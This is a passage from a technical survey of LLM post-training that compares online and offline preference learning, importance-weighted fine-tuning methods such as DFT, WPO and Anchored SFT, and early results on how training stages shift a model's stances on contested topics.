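Extra data can also make a problem easier to solve even when it is redundant, just as filling in more squares of a Sudoku helps although the printed numbers already determine the solution. If this explained the advantage of online training, adding more redundant data should increase it. But when summaries were generated and labelled for the posts in the SFT dataset as well, nearly tripling the online training set, the win rate barely changed.

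The human pairs came from many different models, and reward models might learn more from such varied data than policies do. To test this, they built a narrower dataset in which the SFT model wrote both summaries in every pair and GPT-4o picked the winner. A round of online DPO still improved the model that offline DPO had produced. But when both runs started from the SFT model, online and offline training did about equally well. They find this unsurprising, since both runs train on the SFT model's own summaries and differ mainly in the source of the labels. But the result suggests that fresh answers matter more than they allow. The procedure still used a reward model and summaries were as hard to write as before, yet online training from the SFT model lost its advantage once that model had also written the fixed dataset.

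Finally, reward models might generalize better to unfamiliar answers. One experiment compared three judges built from the same network and data: an ordinary reward model that scores a whole summary, a judge that sums the policy's log-probabilities over tokens, and DPO's implicit reward, which also subtracts the reference model's log-probabilities. The ordinary reward model was the most accurate on held-out human pairs, and DPO's implicit reward was the least. The order was the same when each judge picked the best of $n$ summaries, as $n$ grew. So the reward model generalizes better, but it is also better on familiar data, and that difference needs a separate explanation.

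### Judging is easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues favour an explanation based on the idea that checking a solution is often simpler than finding one. In their maze example, learning to judge routes only requires seeing that a route which reaches the exit without crossing a wall is better than one that doesn't, while learning to walk the maze requires knowing the right direction at every point.

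The same may hold for summaries. Neural networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions, so if the true reward is simple, the first stage of RLHF will find a simple judge close to it. Reinforcement learning then looks for the best policy according to that judge. The procedure therefore searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple judge, while DPO searches among all policies. "All Roads Lead to Likelihood" proves that maximizing the likelihood of the labels over the smaller set would give the same result as the two-stage procedure, provided that the networks can represent the solutions. The only known way to impose that restriction is to train a judge first.

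DPO does have a judge of sorts in its implicit reward, but that reward is a sum over tokens, and each token's share depends on what is likely to follow it. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, write out what the policy has to learn about an unfinished answer:

$$q(\text{opening}) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{rest}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]$$

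In the first section's example of the email to the professor, suppose the reward is 3 if the reply apologizes and 0 if it doesn't, with $\beta = 1$. The reference model opens half its replies with "Dear" and half with "Hey", and it apologizes in 60% of the "Dear" replies and 10% of the "Hey" replies. Then $q$ is 2.52 for "Dear" and 1.07 for "Hey", and the ideal policy opens with "Dear" 81% of the time, even though the reward doesn't depend on the greeting. A reward model only has to learn what an apology looks like, but the policy also has to learn how each opening changes the chance of one.

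There is some direct evidence that summaries are easy to judge. Swamy and colleagues used reward models of different sizes to pick the best of several summaries. A reward model much smaller than the policy did about as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better.

They also derived a prediction that could have failed. If the benefit comes from judging being simpler than writing, it should disappear on tasks where the two are equally hard. They tried two such tasks:

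- Two-word summaries. With so few tokens to choose, writing involves almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and ranked the training pairs, and an online round after offline DPO raised the win rate by about 1 point at most, measured on 6,000 posts.
- Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, which roughly counts how many words of a human reference summary appear, in order, in the new one. A perfect judge would have to know the reference summary for every post, and a policy that knew it could simply copy it. The online round brought no improvement. A second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so there was still room to improve.

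### What the two tests leave open

Both tests changed more than the relative difficulty of judging and writing. There are far fewer two-word summaries than 53-token ones, so a fixed dataset covers a much larger share of them, and an explanation based on coverage would also predict a smaller gap. In the ROUGE-L test, the fixed dataset came from the SFT model, as it did in the narrow-data experiment where the first online round showed no advantage. The ROUGE-L reward model may also have been poor, because it's hard to guess from a post which words someone used to summarize it, and no explanation predicts that labels from a poor reward model will help.

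The two-word test is evidence against the view that fresh answers alone are enough. GPT-4o wrote the fixed pairs, so the policy's own summaries were new training data, but they hardly helped.

The steady gap across dataset sizes is harder to interpret. The favoured explanation predicts no gap with unlimited data, because enough pairs would determine the policy directly. Swamy and colleagues suggest that summarization would need far more data than they had. If so, their data can't test this prediction. The main comparison also changed the contrast within each pair. The best and worst of 25 summaries probably differ more than two summaries that a person happened to compare, and Pan and colleagues' results suggest that improving the chosen answers helps on its own.

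### Coverage

Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, attribute the gap to what the fixed dataset leaves out. Suppose DPO's implicit reward has a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$ on the reference model's answers. They prove that DPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective is then at most of order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $C$ is the largest factor by which any available policy could raise the probability of any answer above its reference value. For RLHF with an equally accurate reward model, $C$ has to be taken over only the policies within a KL divergence of $2R/\beta$ from the reference model, where $R$ is the largest absolute score the reward model can give. They suspect that covering the best policy alone, a slightly weaker condition, would not be enough.

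Their counterexample shows how a small error in DPO's implicit reward can move the policy far from the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers a probability of 0.5 each and never gives a third. If $\beta = 1$ and DPO's implicit reward is 0.1 too low for both answers, each answer's probability falls to 0.452. The remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer, so the KL divergence from the reference model is infinite. The same error in a reward model would be harmless, because lowering both scores by 0.1 doesn't change the optimal policy.

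A real model gives every answer some probability, but exact RLHF and DPO still differ. If all scores lie between 0 and 3 and $\beta = 1$, exact RLHF can make an answer at most $e^3 \approx 20$ times as likely as before. The DPO loss sets no such limit on answers outside the data.

Coverage doesn't require the data to contain the best answer, as another of their examples shows. A policy scores three answers by their features, and the second answer's features lie halfway between those of the other two. The reference model gives each answer with probability 1/3. The policy is then trained on pairs in which the second answer beats the first, until the second's implicit reward is higher by 1. This changes the three probabilities to 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. Both answers in the data become rarer, as in likelihood displacement, but this is the right outcome if the third answer is best.

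One test of the coverage theory is HyPO (Hybrid Preference Optimization), which runs DPO on the fixed pairs and adds a KL penalty computed on answers the current model has just written. Those answers need no labels. Compared with DPO alone, HyPO raised the win rate on forum-post summaries from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence from the reference model fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. Fresh answers can therefore help without a judge, so the difference between judging and writing can't explain that part of the benefit. But HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, so coverage seems to explain only part of the gap.

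### When the policy can't express the true reward

DPO can also go wrong on a dataset that covers everything. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) point out in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* that a neural network can represent only some policies, and so only some implicit rewards. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO learns the implicit reward whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones, weighting each pair of answers by how often it appears in the data. Changing those frequencies can change the policy, even if every label follows the true reward.

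In their example, three answers E, F and G have rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the reference model gives them equally often. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and the answers' probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. Making E more likely than G therefore makes F, the best answer, less likely. They prove the result for large $\beta$, and it also holds at $\beta = 1$ with unlimited data:

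| Training | E | F | G | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.00 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare E and G | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 | 0.85 |
| DPO, almost all pairs compare E and F | 0.186 | 0.507 | 0.307 | 1.20 |
| DPO, equal numbers of all three pairs | 0.205 | 0.481 | 0.314 | 1.17 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 0.090 | 0.664 | 0.245 | 1.42 |

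With the wrong mix of pairs, DPO makes the policy worse than it was before training, and even with a balanced mix the policy performs much worse than one trained with RLHF. This doesn't contradict the coverage theorem, because the theorem assumes an accurate implicit reward, which a policy this limited can't provide.

Shi and colleagues work out which method wins when the networks have different limits:

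| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model can't |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the ideal policy | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| Policy can't | RLHF is at least as good, even if DPO uses fresh answers | Either can win |

If the reward model and the policy have the same limits, RLHF and offline DPO again perform equally well, and DPO on fresh answers can outperform both. Training a reward model first therefore doesn't guarantee a better policy.

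One experiment tested this with GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, on a dataset about safe answers. RLHF and DPO both trained on fresh answers, so the experiment separates the effect of the reward model from that of freshness. RLHF did better when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen and RLHF had a perfect reward model. DPO did better when the whole policy was trained but only the last part of the reward model was.

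The amount of data also matters. In tests with 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, an ordinary reward model learned the preferences better than DPO's implicit reward did when data were scarce. The accompanying theory attributes this to sparsity. If only $k$ of $d$ features affect the reward, a reward model's squared error after $n$ pairs can shrink like $k\log d/n$, while DPO's shrinks like $d/n$ because the policy also has to learn how early tokens affect later ones. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, that is a 14-fold difference, constants aside. This formalizes the idea that judging is simpler than writing, but the faster rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features it uses, which is generally too slow to compute. The efficient alternative has an error bound that shrinks only like $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, which is no better than $d/n$ for datasets large enough for the lower bound on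 DPO's error to apply.

Gopalan and colleagues propose AuxDPO, a remedy that needs no fresh answers. It adds an adjustable correction to the implicit reward of each training answer, restricted so that it accounts for the part of the true reward that the policy can't represent. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult questions from many fields. The model scored 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. This suggests that some of DPO's shortfall can be corrected with a fixed dataset. But they compared AuxDPO only with other offline methods, so the result doesn't measure how much of the gap to online training it closes.

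### Fresh answers or negative weights?

Most of these comparisons use rejected answers on both sides, so they can't establish whether fresh answers would also help filtered cloning. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, varied the two things separately:

| | Fixed answers | Fresh answers |
|---|---|---|
| Positive weights only | SFT on chosen answers, offline reward-weighted regression, offline best-of-n | Online reward-weighted regression, online best-of-n, ReST |
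| Positive and negative weights | DPO, IPO | Online DPO, REINFORCE, PPO |

Some of their tasks had artificial rewards that depended only on an answer's length. In one, shorter was always better, so the reference model rarely gave the best answers. In another, answers of average length scored highest. They also used AlpacaFarm, a benchmark that simulates human preferences, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and UltraFeedback with the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model.

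Fresh answers helped even when training used only positive weights, so a developer can benefit from them without using any rejected answers. For a fixed total number of samples, best-of-n learned faster in a small test problem when it drew them in smaller batches from more recent versions of the policy. Reward-weighted regression benefited in the same way on AlpacaFarm and when shorter answers were better.

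Negative weights helped even when the answers came from a fixed dataset. DPO beat SFT on the chosen answers in AlpacaFarm, in UltraFeedback and in the setting where shorter answers were better. In the small test problem, where answers were ten tokens long and the exact reward was known, offline best-of-n matched IPO after a penalty on dispreferred answers was added.

The combination did best when good answers were rare. There, DPO on fresh pairs learned faster and ended with shorter answers than offline DPO, PPO or online reward-weighted regression. When the best length was already the most common one, all the methods did about equally well, and the freshness of the answers hardly mattered. So a developer who wants to reinforce a model's common behavior may need neither refinement. Both should matter more for a behavior like admitting mistakes, if the model does it only once in a thousand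 answers.

Tajwar and colleagues explain both effects by the difference between forward and reverse KL. Weighted imitation on a fixed dataset minimizes the forward KL, which pushes the model to cover every good answer. The same loss on fresh answers minimizes a form of the reverse KL, which lets the model concentrate on a few of them. Filtered cloning that draws new answers after every step amounts to REINFORCE, so in the earlier greeting example the model would settle on one good greeting.

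This makes it less obvious why negative weights should help once the answers are fresh. When a policy trains on its own answers, weighting right ones by 1 and wrong ones by −1 gives the same average update as weighting right ones by 2 and ignoring wrong ones, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't change REINFORCE's average update. The benefit has to come from something else, such as less noise in each batch, several steps on the same batch, or the greater weight DPO gives to pairs the model ranks wrongly. Tajwar and colleagues favour the first explanation, that each batch gives a stronger and less noisy signal.

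The same argument helps explain a result on reasoning tasks. According to *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), training that only penalizes wrong answers often matches or exceeds standard reinforcement learning. On fresh answers, weighting wrong answers −1 and right answers 0 has the same average effect as weighting wrong answers 0 and right answers 1, which is filtered cloning.

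Developers can take several training steps on each batch of answers before drawing new ones, so freshness is a matter of degree. In the test where shorter answers scored higher, best-of-n worked better with two steps than with one, but many more steps made it worse because the policy stayed close to the outdated answers. PPO did about as well with eight steps as with one. It uses importance weights to ignore answers whose probability has changed too much since the policy generated them.

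### Does fresh data reduce forgetting?

Fine-tuning can damage abilities that it wasn't meant to affect, which researchers call forgetting. Pari, Shenfeld and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that online reinforcement learning causes less of it. One possible reason follows from the KL divergence. Suppose a judge accepts some answers and rejects the rest, and the reference model gives an accepted answer with probability $a$. For any policy $\pi$ that gives only accepted answers,

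$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}}) + \log\frac{1}{a}$$

where $\pi_{\text{clone}}$ is the reference model with the rejected answers removed and the others scaled up. The first term is zero only when $\pi$ is the clone, so no other policy satisfies the judge with so small a change.

In the four-answer example, where the judge accepts C and D, the clone has a KL divergence of 1.61 from the reference model. A model that imitates an outside expert who always answers D is accepted just as often, but its divergence is 3.00. With real text, the unnecessary divergence might come from copying the expert's phrasing, formatting or favourite examples.

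Geng and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since SFT on a model's own answers did much less damage than SFT on other models' answers. But those other models were also weaker, which would explain part of the damage regardless of distance.

Song and colleagues compared DPO and HyPO on the same preference data by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, DPO lowered the model's score from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO, with its penalty on fresh answers, left it almost unchanged at 8.09. On AlpacaEval 2, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 26.0% to 30.7% with HyPO and to 28.4% with DPO. On school mathematics, however, both methods lowered the model's score by about a point. The penalty keeps the policy close to the reference model only on the training prompts, and answers to other prompts can still change because they depend on the same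 parameters.

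## Can importance weights replace fresh answers?

Training on fresh answers takes a lot of work, because the model has to write new batches throughout training and something has to judge them. Importance weights might reduce that work by letting developers reuse old answers. Suppose an old policy $\mu$ wrote the answers in a dataset, and a developer wants the average reward or loss over the answers that the current policy $\pi$ would give. The developer can get the right average from the old answers by multiplying each one's reward or loss by its importance weight, $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$, as in the derivation of filtered cloning's lower bound.

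In the four-answer example, matching the ideal policy at $\beta = 1$ requires weighting the reference model's answers A to D by 0.29, 0.79, 2.16 and 5.86. Their weighted average reward is then 1.76, exactly the ideal policy's average reward, even though no answers were sampled from the ideal policy.

### How the weights use up the data

That calculation assumes unlimited data. D accounts for half of the ideal policy's reward, but a batch of 20 reference answers has a 36% chance of containing no D, and weights can only be applied to answers in the batch. If D appears once, it counts as much as 20 copies of A, so the estimate depends heavily on a single draw.

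The usual measure of this loss is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give a roughly equally precise estimate:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With weights of $e^{r}$, 1,000 old answers are worth about 380 fresh ones. With weights of $e^{2r}$, which target the ideal policy for $\beta = 0.5$, they are worth about 110.

Long answers make this much worse, because an answer's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose two policies differ only slightly, so that each token's ratio is 0.9 or 1.1 with equal chance. The effective sample size is then 14% of the data for 200-token answers and about 0.005% for 1,000-token answers.

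*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proves a bound on the error of an importance-weighted reward model, and the bound grows in proportion to the largest weight. Developers therefore cap the weights, raise them to a small power, or weight each token by its own ratio, as PPO does. These methods reduce noise but add some bias. For example, weighting tokens separately ignores the possibility that the current policy would never have written the preceding text.

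Weights can still work when the old policy often produces good answers. *DRIFT*, a 2026 method for multi-turn tasks, samples attempts once from a fixed reference policy, weights them by their return and runs SFT on the weighted attempts. It matched or exceeded the reinforcement learning methods it was compared with.

### Importance-weighted SFT

Filtered cloning maximizes a lower bound on expected reward that loosens as the policy moves away from its data. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by weighting the accepted answers $D^+$:

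$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim D^+}\left[\frac{q(y)}{\mu(y)}\,\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

Here $q$ is a slightly outdated copy of the policy being trained. Moving $q$ closer to the current policy tightens the bound but makes the weights noisier.

With unlimited data, if the judge accepts answer $y$ with probability $a(y)$, the accepted answers follow a distribution proportional to $\mu(y)\,a(y)$. Multiplying by $q(y)/\mu(y)$ leaves $q(y)\,a(y)$, which is what a developer would get by sampling new answers from $q$ and filtering them. Each exact fit is therefore another round of filtered cloning without new answers.

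Qin and Springenberg illustrate this with two levers, one that succeeds half the time and one that always succeeds. The reference policy $\mu$ pulls them equally often, so the better lever accounts for two thirds of the successes, and a policy trained to imitate only the successes pulls it two thirds of the time. Training with the importance weights ends at a policy that always pulls it. The extra information comes from knowing $\mu$: if the reference policy pulled both levers equally often, a two-to-one ratio among the successes shows which lever is better. Qin and Springenberg instead describe this as recovering information from the discarded failures.

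A wrong $\mu$ can therefore do harm. Suppose the reference policy pulled the worse lever 80% of the time, but the weights are computed for an even split. The worse lever then makes up two thirds of the successes, each fit doubles the odds of pulling it, and the policy ends up always pulling it. Plain filtered cloning would have pulled the better lever a third of the time.

In their main language-model experiment, Qin and Springenberg trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning problems with solutions by Google's Gemini Flash. They couldn't access Gemini's probabilities, so they had to guess $\mu$ using the probabilities of the model they were training. Each problem had only one solution, so the weights could make some problems count more but couldn't favour one solution to a problem over another.

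The weighted model scored 66.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, compared with 56.7% for ordinary SFT on the same data, a difference of three problems. On the first AIME paper of 2025, which has 15 problems, the weighted model solved one fewer than the SFT model, scoring 53.3% compared with 60.0%, according to Qin and Springenberg's model card. The experiment is too small to show that the weights helped.

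### Does SFT contain a hidden reward?

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, use importance weights to diagnose what is wrong with SFT itself. They rewrite its gradient on a dataset answer $y^*$ as an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y^*) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^*]}{\pi_\theta(y)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

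This looks like REINFORCE with a reward of 1 for reproducing the dataset's answer exactly, 0 for anything else, and an extra weight of one over the answer's probability. Wu and colleagues blame that weight for unstable training and poor generalization, since it becomes enormous when the answer is improbable. Their remedy, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), cancels it by multiplying each token's loss by the token's own probability $p_t$:

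$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} = -\sum_t \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the factor as a constant when it computes the gradient.

The identity is correct, but it doesn't show that SFT is unstable. If someone estimated the gradient by sampling, an answer with a probability of one in a million would turn up about once in a million draws and be weighted by a million. SFT takes the answer from the dataset, so the weight and the chance of drawing the answer cancel exactly. Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026) repeat the argument in *GFT* and warn of exploding gradients, but SFT's gradient on the target token's score is $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, so it never exceeds 1.

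The same gradient can be interpreted in other ways. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) treat SFT as a policy gradient on fixed data in which every token has an advantage of 1, and conclude that it needs a limit on the size of updates. Wang and colleagues interpret SFT as having an implicit reward like DPO's, and recommend a lower learning rate. The algebra gives no reason to prefer any of these remedies over the others.

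The DFT loss is easier to understand without the reward. A probability times the gradient of its logarithm is the gradient of the probability itself, so DFT maximizes the sum of the token probabilities, where SFT maximizes the sum of their logarithms. This changes which tokens the model learns from:

| Token's current probability | SFT's push on its score | DFT's push on its score |
|---|---|---|
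| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 |

DFT hardly trains the model on anything it assigns low probability. It also ends at a different result from SFT. If 60% of the example answers take one side of a disputed question and 40% take the other, a model trained with SFT learns to split its answers in the same proportions, while one trained with DFT learns to give the majority side every time.

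This accounts for several results. In a test on factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.2% to 36.6% and DFT lowered it to 30.1%, as one would expect if the model often gave the correct answers low probability. DFT also left more tokens with very high or very low probabilities than SFT did. Wu and colleagues also tested the version that their derivation implies, which weights each answer by its whole-answer probability. It averaged 15.8 over five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 15.9 before training and 31.6 for DFT, which weights each token separately. They attribute this result to whole-answer probabilities being too small to train with. That is reasonable, but it means that the reward argument explains little of DFT's success.

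DFT's gains in mathematics were large. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 18.0 after ordinary SFT on the same 100,000 problems, and DFT also beat SFT with four other models. In a further test, the 1.5B model wrote four solutions to each problem and trained only on the correct ones. Filtered cloning scored 24.0 and DFT scored 35.4. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt, reached 32.0. This is the best evidence that reweighting old answers can match training on fresh ones.

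Part of the gain may come from how Wu and colleagues measured it. They sampled every token from the model's unadjusted probabilities (a temperature of 1.0), which favours a model that has learned to concentrate probability on its most likely tokens. Lowering the temperature of the SFT model might have had a similar effect without any further training.

### Anchored and Proximal SFT

Zhu and colleagues show in the Anchored SFT paper that DFT fits the same framework as importance-weighted SFT, with a particular choice of $q$. In effect, DFT on whole answers multiplies by $\pi(y)$ but doesn't divide by $\mu(y)$. Without that division, an answer gets more weight in training because it was common in the data.

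In the earlier example, answers A, B, C and D succeed with probabilities of 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and one round of filtered cloning reaches a success rate of 0.6. Repeated refitting with correct importance weights leads to a policy that always answers D and so always succeeds. With DFT's weights, the policy stops answering D because D was rare to begin with. It ends up answering B two thirds of the time and C one third, for a success rate of 0.44.

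Zhu and colleagues call this kind of feedback distributional drift. Anchored SFT restrains it by adding a penalty to the DFT loss, 0.05 times the KL divergence from the starting model to the policy. They tested it on mathematics with Qwen2.5-7B and on medical multiple-choice questions with the older LLaMA-2-7B, training on 10,000 examples:

| Method | Mathematics (average) | Medicine (average) |
|---|---|---|
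| Before training | 12.6 | 31.4 |
| SFT | 16.7 | 33.4 |
| DFT | 27.8 | 29.2 |
| Anchored SFT | 28.8 | 42.0 |

The penalty mattered most in medicine, where DFT alone made the model worse. With 100,000 examples, DFT no longer made it worse, and its medical average of 38.1 was close to Anchored SFT's 40.0.

Proximal SFT uses PPO's clipping instead. It compares each token's probability with its value under a recent copy of the model, and stops raising the probability once the ratio exceeds 1.28. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 47.0 with this method, slightly below its 48.0 with SFT. But the model kept more of its ability to follow precise instructions, where its score fell from 73.9 to 73.0 with Proximal SFT and to 54.4 with SFT. Adding a KL penalty to SFT didn't preserve this ability (55.4). Neither did starting Proximal SFT with a warm-up phase of ordinary SFT (55.1), though the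 warm-up raised the mathematics average to 48.2.

### Comparisons by other researchers

Gan and colleagues compared most of these methods on two sizes of Qwen2.5-Math. These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 28.5 | 48.3 |
| SFT | 46.8 | 53.6 |
| Proximal SFT | 43.9 | 53.7 |
| Anchored SFT | 43.6 | 58.5 |
| DFT | 49.7 | 56.8 |
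| GRPO | 49.4 | 58.8 |
| GFT | 54.9 | 61.8 |

DFT leads SFT by 2.9 points on the smaller model here, compared with 13.6 in the original paper, though the benchmarks are mostly different. Anchored SFT does worse than SFT on one model and much better on the other. Group Fine-Tuning (GFT) does best, but four of the eight answers it uses for each problem come from the model in training, so it isn't a substitute for fresh answers. It also gives below-average answers negative weights.

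*Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses fresh answers only to set the weights. Before each update, the model attempts the problem twice, and training weights the expert's solution by the share of attempts that failed. This emphasizes what the model can't yet do, while DFT emphasizes what the model already gives high probability, yet both methods beat SFT in their developers' tests. On MATH-500, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 56.4% before training, 52.2% after SFT, 57.4% with the weights and 59.4% with GRPO, so most of the weights' advantage over SFT came from avoiding the drop that SFT caused.

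Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where a program can check the answer, so we can infer little from it about teaching values. The closest results are about whether a model stays truthful while it learns something else. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), training on mathematics lowered the TruthfulQA scores of three models, and in each case the score fell less with DFT than with SFT. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, it fell from 67.0 to 59.5 with SFT and to 65.1 with DFT. Importance-weighted SFT scored slightly higher than SFT on two models and clearly lower on the third.

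Instilling a disposition is harder than preserving one, and DFT could make it harder still because it trains less on words the model finds unlikely. If a model almost never begins a sentence by admitting a mistake, and gives the first word of such a sentence a probability of 0.001, DFT's update toward that word is a thousandth the size of SFT's.

### Weighting preference pairs

Weights can also make old preference pairs resemble new ones. Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO), which Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *WPO*, introduced, multiplies the DPO loss on each pair by the current policy's probabilities of both answers:

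$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,\,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\operatorname{sg}\big(\pi_\theta(y_w)\,\pi_\theta(y_l)\big)\,\log\sigma(m)\Big]$$

Zhou and colleagues justify this with a thought experiment. If we sampled pairs from the current policy forever and kept only those with a label in the dataset, each labelled pair would turn up in proportion to the product of the policy's probabilities for its two answers.

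Ackermann and colleagues object that WPO's weight isn't a correct off-policy correction. The old policy's probabilities already determined which pairs entered the dataset, so the weight should be the ratio of new to old probabilities for both answers. WPO's weight is right only if the old policy gave every answer the same probability. The thought experiment is sound under its assumption that the dataset is a lookup table in which each distinct pair counts once, but the objection is right if the aim is to reproduce the loss on fresh pairs.

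WPO's weights can give a very different result from correct weights. The reference model produces the pair A and B 20 times as often as C and D, while the ideal policy produces C and D 2.7 times as often as A and B. With correct weights, C and D would count 2.7 times as much as A and B in training. With WPO's weights, A and B would still count about seven times as much as C and D.

In practice, WPO uses the average probability per token, adjusted for the model's confidence at each token, because multiplying the probabilities across a whole answer gives tiny, erratic values. The resulting weight roughly measures how natural an answer is for the current model. This may be the best available choice for a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose answers come from many models and where the probabilities those models gave them are unknown.

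WPO scored higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had a length-adjusted win rate of 24.4% with WPO, compared with 20.6% with DPO, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct had 33.8% with WPO, compared with 28.2% with DPO. Ackermann and colleagues write that WPO consistently improved on DPO in their experiments too, but their table shows it ahead in only three of six settings.

Their own method applies the correct ratio to the reward model. PPO trains the policy on fresh answers as usual, and at intervals the developers refit the reward model to the old preference pairs, weighted to resemble the policy's current answers. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter model, the method raised the win rate from 62.9% to 73.6%. However, they raised the weights to the power 0.001 to control the noise, so a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only about 1.4% more. They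 also moved the KL penalty's reference point to the latest policy at each stage. In a separate run, that change alone raised PPO's win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, so most of the improvement came from moving the reference point rather than from the weights.

The WPO experiments also allow a rough comparison between weighting old pairs and adding fresh answers. For the Mistral model, the weights raised DPO's win rate by 3.8 points, while adding the model's own answers to the training data, without weights, raised it by 17.3 points. For Llama, the gains were 5.6 and 16.0 points. The new data may also have been better in other ways, so freshness may not explain the whole difference. Using both raised the win rate further, to 42.0% for Mistral and 45.8% for Llama.

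## Which stage of training sets a model's values?

Most of the experiments so far scored models on mathematics, instruction following or chat quality. Researchers need a different kind of measurement to find out where a model's values come from, and their choice of what to measure affects the answer.

### Stances and choices

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) treat a value as the position a model's answers express on a contested topic. Their 550 test questions, adapted from prompts by people in 75 countries, cover 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, with 50 questions on each. A model answers every question five times, and GPT-4o estimates the probability that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or is neutral. If the average probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.45 during a stage of training, the drift is +0.15. Two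 of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and found 92% agreement.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) measure choices instead. Each scenario sets two values against each other, and a judge model scores which one the answer follows. In one, a gardener in a hurry demands a yes or no about pruning roses before a frost, so the model has to choose between sounding confident and being honest about what it doesn't know. The researchers follow the psychologist Milton Rokeach, who thought values show most clearly when something challenges them.

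Both tests measure only what a model writes in a short exchange, not how it would behave over a long task or what reasons it would act on. Stance labels also merge different kinds of behavior. When Bhatia and colleagues examined 500 neutral conversations from a training dataset, 62% were refusals and 38% were balanced discussions. A model that won't talk about abortion and a model that explains both sides well can therefore get the same score.

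### SFT copies the stances in its data

Bhatia and colleagues started with four base models, which had no post-training: Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen 3 with 4 and 8 billion. They ran SFT on one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and OpenAI's chatbots, and Alpaca contains artificial tasks answered by an older OpenAI model.

Training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's neutrality on immigration by 0.38. Nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training (about 69,000 examples), roughly when the researchers saved their first checkpoint. Training on Alpaca left the same model's neutrality almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised its support by 0.15.

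The models reproduced the stances in their training data. Of the examples related to the test questions, 72% were neutral in WildChat and 67% were supportive in Alpaca. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and nobody chose them for their views on immigration. The neutrality in WildChat probably comes from GPT-3.5, which often declined to take sides. OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 with RLHF, so some of what these models learned in SFT may have originated in another model's preference training.

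### Preference training on ordinary data

The researchers then trained the SFT models further with PPO, DPO or SimPO. They used UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgments about which answers are more helpful or less harmful, with about 61,000 pairs from each. They conclude that this stage causes "minimal to no value drift". Here are the changes they report for three topics after training on UltraFeedback, with support first and neutrality second:

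| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05, −0.05 | +0.07, −0.13 | +0.11, −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.11, −0.10 | +0.02, −0.12 | +0.18, −0.17 |
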